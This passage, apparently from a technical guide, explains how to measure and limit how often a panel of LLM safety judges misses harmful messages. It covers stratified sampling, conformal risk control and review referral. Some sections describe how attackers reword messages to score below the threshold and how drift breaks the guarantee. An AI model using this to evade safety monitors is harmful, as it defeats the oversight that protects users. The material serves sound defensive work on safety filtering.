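Rules that combine the same judges' scores usually miss many of the same harmful messages, so the true requirement is probably closer to the last column. But if 1% of traffic is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 160,000 random messages to find even 1,600 harmful ones.

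Test sets often contain fewer independent items than their size implies, because many items are variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 items are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and a test with no misses still leaves a possible miss rate of roughly 1.9%. If an attacker tries a hundred wordings, each based on the response to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

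Public benchmarks can supply more harmful items, but they don't resemble ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but no large public collection of those seems to exist. Benchmark items are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for estimating how much harm a system lets through. An operator with few harmful examples should test only a handful of rules and keep a simple one unless another clearly performs better.

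### Finding the misses among allowed messages

If reviewers label only flagged messages, the measured miss rate is always zero, so they also need to label some allowed ones.

Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 6,000 of those are harmful. They then label a random sample of 2,000 allowed messages and find four harmful ones, or 0.2%. That implies about 1,980 missed harms among the 990,000 allowed messages, so the system misses about 25% of all harmful messages. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 46%.

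The operator can get a better estimate of missed harms from 2,000 labels by sampling high-scoring messages at a higher rate and correcting for that afterwards. Suppose 90,000 of the allowed messages scored between 0.05 and 0.2, and the other 900,000 scored lower. Reviewers label 1,000 from each group and find 21 harmful messages in the higher group and none in the lower. Each label in the higher group stands for 90 messages, so the estimate is 21 × 90 = 1,890 missed harms.

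The lower group is the weak point because each label there stands for 900 messages. Even if 1,000 labeled messages include no harmful ones, the group could still contain about 2,700 missed harms. The whole panel scored these messages low, so an operator worried about shared blind spots shouldn't use nearly all its labels on high-scoring messages.

Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score from a safety model, and the estimate corrects for this by dividing each result by that chance. Poor risk scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. A small constant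 in the formula gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. For three policies, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. User reports correlated only weakly with the estimates, so they would have been a poor substitute.

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check a random part of its work. Its errors matter most when violations are rare. If a labeller recognises 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.5% of acceptable items, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of

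(0.01 − 0.005)/(0.90 − 0.005) ≈ 0.56%.

Dobi and colleagues give this correction but prefer to report the uncorrected figure and track the labeller's error rates separately. For a safety panel, a model that labels the sample may also miss the same harms as the judges, so people should label some of the allowed messages.

### Setting a limit on the miss rate

An operator may prefer to promise a maximum miss rate instead of stating a cost ratio. Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps the miss rate within that limit on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops the method for any bounded measure of error that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the harmful outputs that a monitor misses.

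The operator takes *n* labelled harmful messages and chooses the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the limit.

If the held-out data contain 199 harmful messages and the limit on missed harms is 5%, the threshold can miss nine of them, so it is set at the tenth-lowest of their combined scores. A new harmful message gets through only if it scores below that threshold, which means it is among the ten lowest of all 200 scores. If it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places, the chance of missing it is 10/200, or 5%. This depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if they are badly calibrated.

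With fewer than 19 harmful examples, only a threshold that flags everything can guarantee a 5% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. The operator must also fix the combining rule before setting the threshold. Kotte (2026) proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that a learned combination of scores keeps the guarantee if the data used to learn it are separate from the data used to set the threshold. An operator that chose its rule on the selection set therefore needs another set of harmful messages for this step.

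The 5% is an average over all the samples of 199 messages the operator might have drawn. For any one sample, there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps this chance below a chosen level. In the example, allowing five misses instead of nine reduces the chance to about 6%.

Neither version limits false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues tested both on answers to mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. A weak judge can always meet a limit on misses by flagging nearly everything, so the operator still has to check how many false alarms the threshold produces.

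The exact definition of the limit matters too. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. Like a limit on the share of allowed items that are harmful, this can be too loose when harm is rare. Even a limit on the overall miss rate can leave one type of harm poorly covered. If weapons make up 5% of harmful messages and hate speech the rest, a system could miss 43% of the weapons messages and 3% of the hate speech and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents' tool use by giving each type of input its own limit and threshold, and pooling types that have too few examples.

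### Why attackers and drift break the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the calibration messages and the new message are "exchangeable", meaning that their order carries no information. The new message is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 places.

Attackers deliberately break this assumption by writing messages to score below the threshold, which makes their messages far more likely to rank lowest. For example, a limit calibrated on the original replies would not have held for the manipulated replies that WildGuard always missed. Calibrating on known attacks helps only if new attacks are similar. The limit also applies only to a single message, not to a series of retries.

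Ordinary changes in traffic can do the same damage. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate exceeded its limit. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result failed just as often. It worked much better when the data changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in one test. But it would be hard to use in a safety filter, because the operator rarely learns whether an allowed message was harmful.

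### When to send a message to a person

The calculation for consulting a second judge also works for human review. With a cost ratio of 4 and a perfect review that costs 0.5, the system should refer messages with *p* between 0.125 and 0.5. If a review costs more than 0.8, the system should never refer a message, because the better automatic decision always has an expected cost of 0.8 or less.

How much referral helps depends on whether the system can tell which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to 25%. Kotte gives the smallest share that any method must refer to bring an error rate of *μ* down to *α*:

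(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

For Gemma's improvement, that minimum is about 10%. Gemma needed 50% because it had correctly judged many of the items it was unsure about.

Disagreement among judges is one sign of an unreliable verdict, but it doesn't reveal errors the judges share. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) developed SCUR, a risk score that also uses other signs and doesn't require correct labels. It fits a model of how each judge tends to respond, then predicts each judge's answer from the others' answers. The score rises when the predicted verdict is close to even, when judges are unsure or depart from their predicted answers, or when changing the order of the options or the wording of the instructions changes the predictions.

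Across five benchmarks and five ways of combining votes, accepting only the 80% of panel decisions with the lowest SCUR risk scores raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and accepting only the half with the lowest scores raised it by 12.2. SCUR gave one unanimous but wrong decision a risk score of 0.967 out of 1 because the decision was extremely sensitive to changes in how the judges saw the question.

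A simpler measure than SCUR provides much of the gain. Across the benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong 26.9% of the time. In the half of decisions ranked safest, the error rate was 14.7% when Ba and colleagues ranked them by SCUR, and 17.4% when they ranked them by how close the panel's average probability was to one half. An operator could reasonably start with the simpler measure and add SCUR if unanimous mistakes are a problem. The benchmarks covered tasks such as choosing the better answer and detecting false statements, not safety screening. A low risk score also doesn't guarantee that a decision is right.

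SCUR also ranks decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, but a safety filter would be better served by ranking them by expected cost. With a cost ratio of 4, an "allow" verdict with a 15% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a "flag" verdict with a 40% chance of being wrong. Reviewers should check the "allow" verdict first, even though it is more likely to be correct.

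### Signs that a deployed rule is failing

Several measurements can reveal a problem before a serious incident does:

- Reviewers find more harm in the random sample of allowed messages. This is the most direct evidence that misses are rising.
- The judges' scores change on a fixed set of old messages. A provider may have updated a model, so the operator has to refit the curves.
- The share of traffic that the system flags rises or falls sharply while the scores on the old messages stay the same. The traffic has probably changed.
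- Messages with a combined probability near 0.2 are no longer harmful about 20% of the time.
- One judge starts to disagree with the others more often, or fails to return a score more often, especially on harmful messages.
- Many similar messages score just below the threshold, particularly if they come from a few accounts. Someone may be searching for wording that gets through.
- Reviewers overturn more flags, or the queue grows faster than they can read it.
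- Users report a kind of harm that the samples never contain.

Some of these numbers will move by chance. Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly average shifts by more than the smallest change its samples can reliably detect, which for three policies is 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. To detect changes that small, it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. An operator that labels 2,000 allowed messages a week and finds eight harmful ones instead of four can't yet tell whether anything has changed. It can label a few thousand more to find out, and meanwhile lower the threshold or refer more messages to people.
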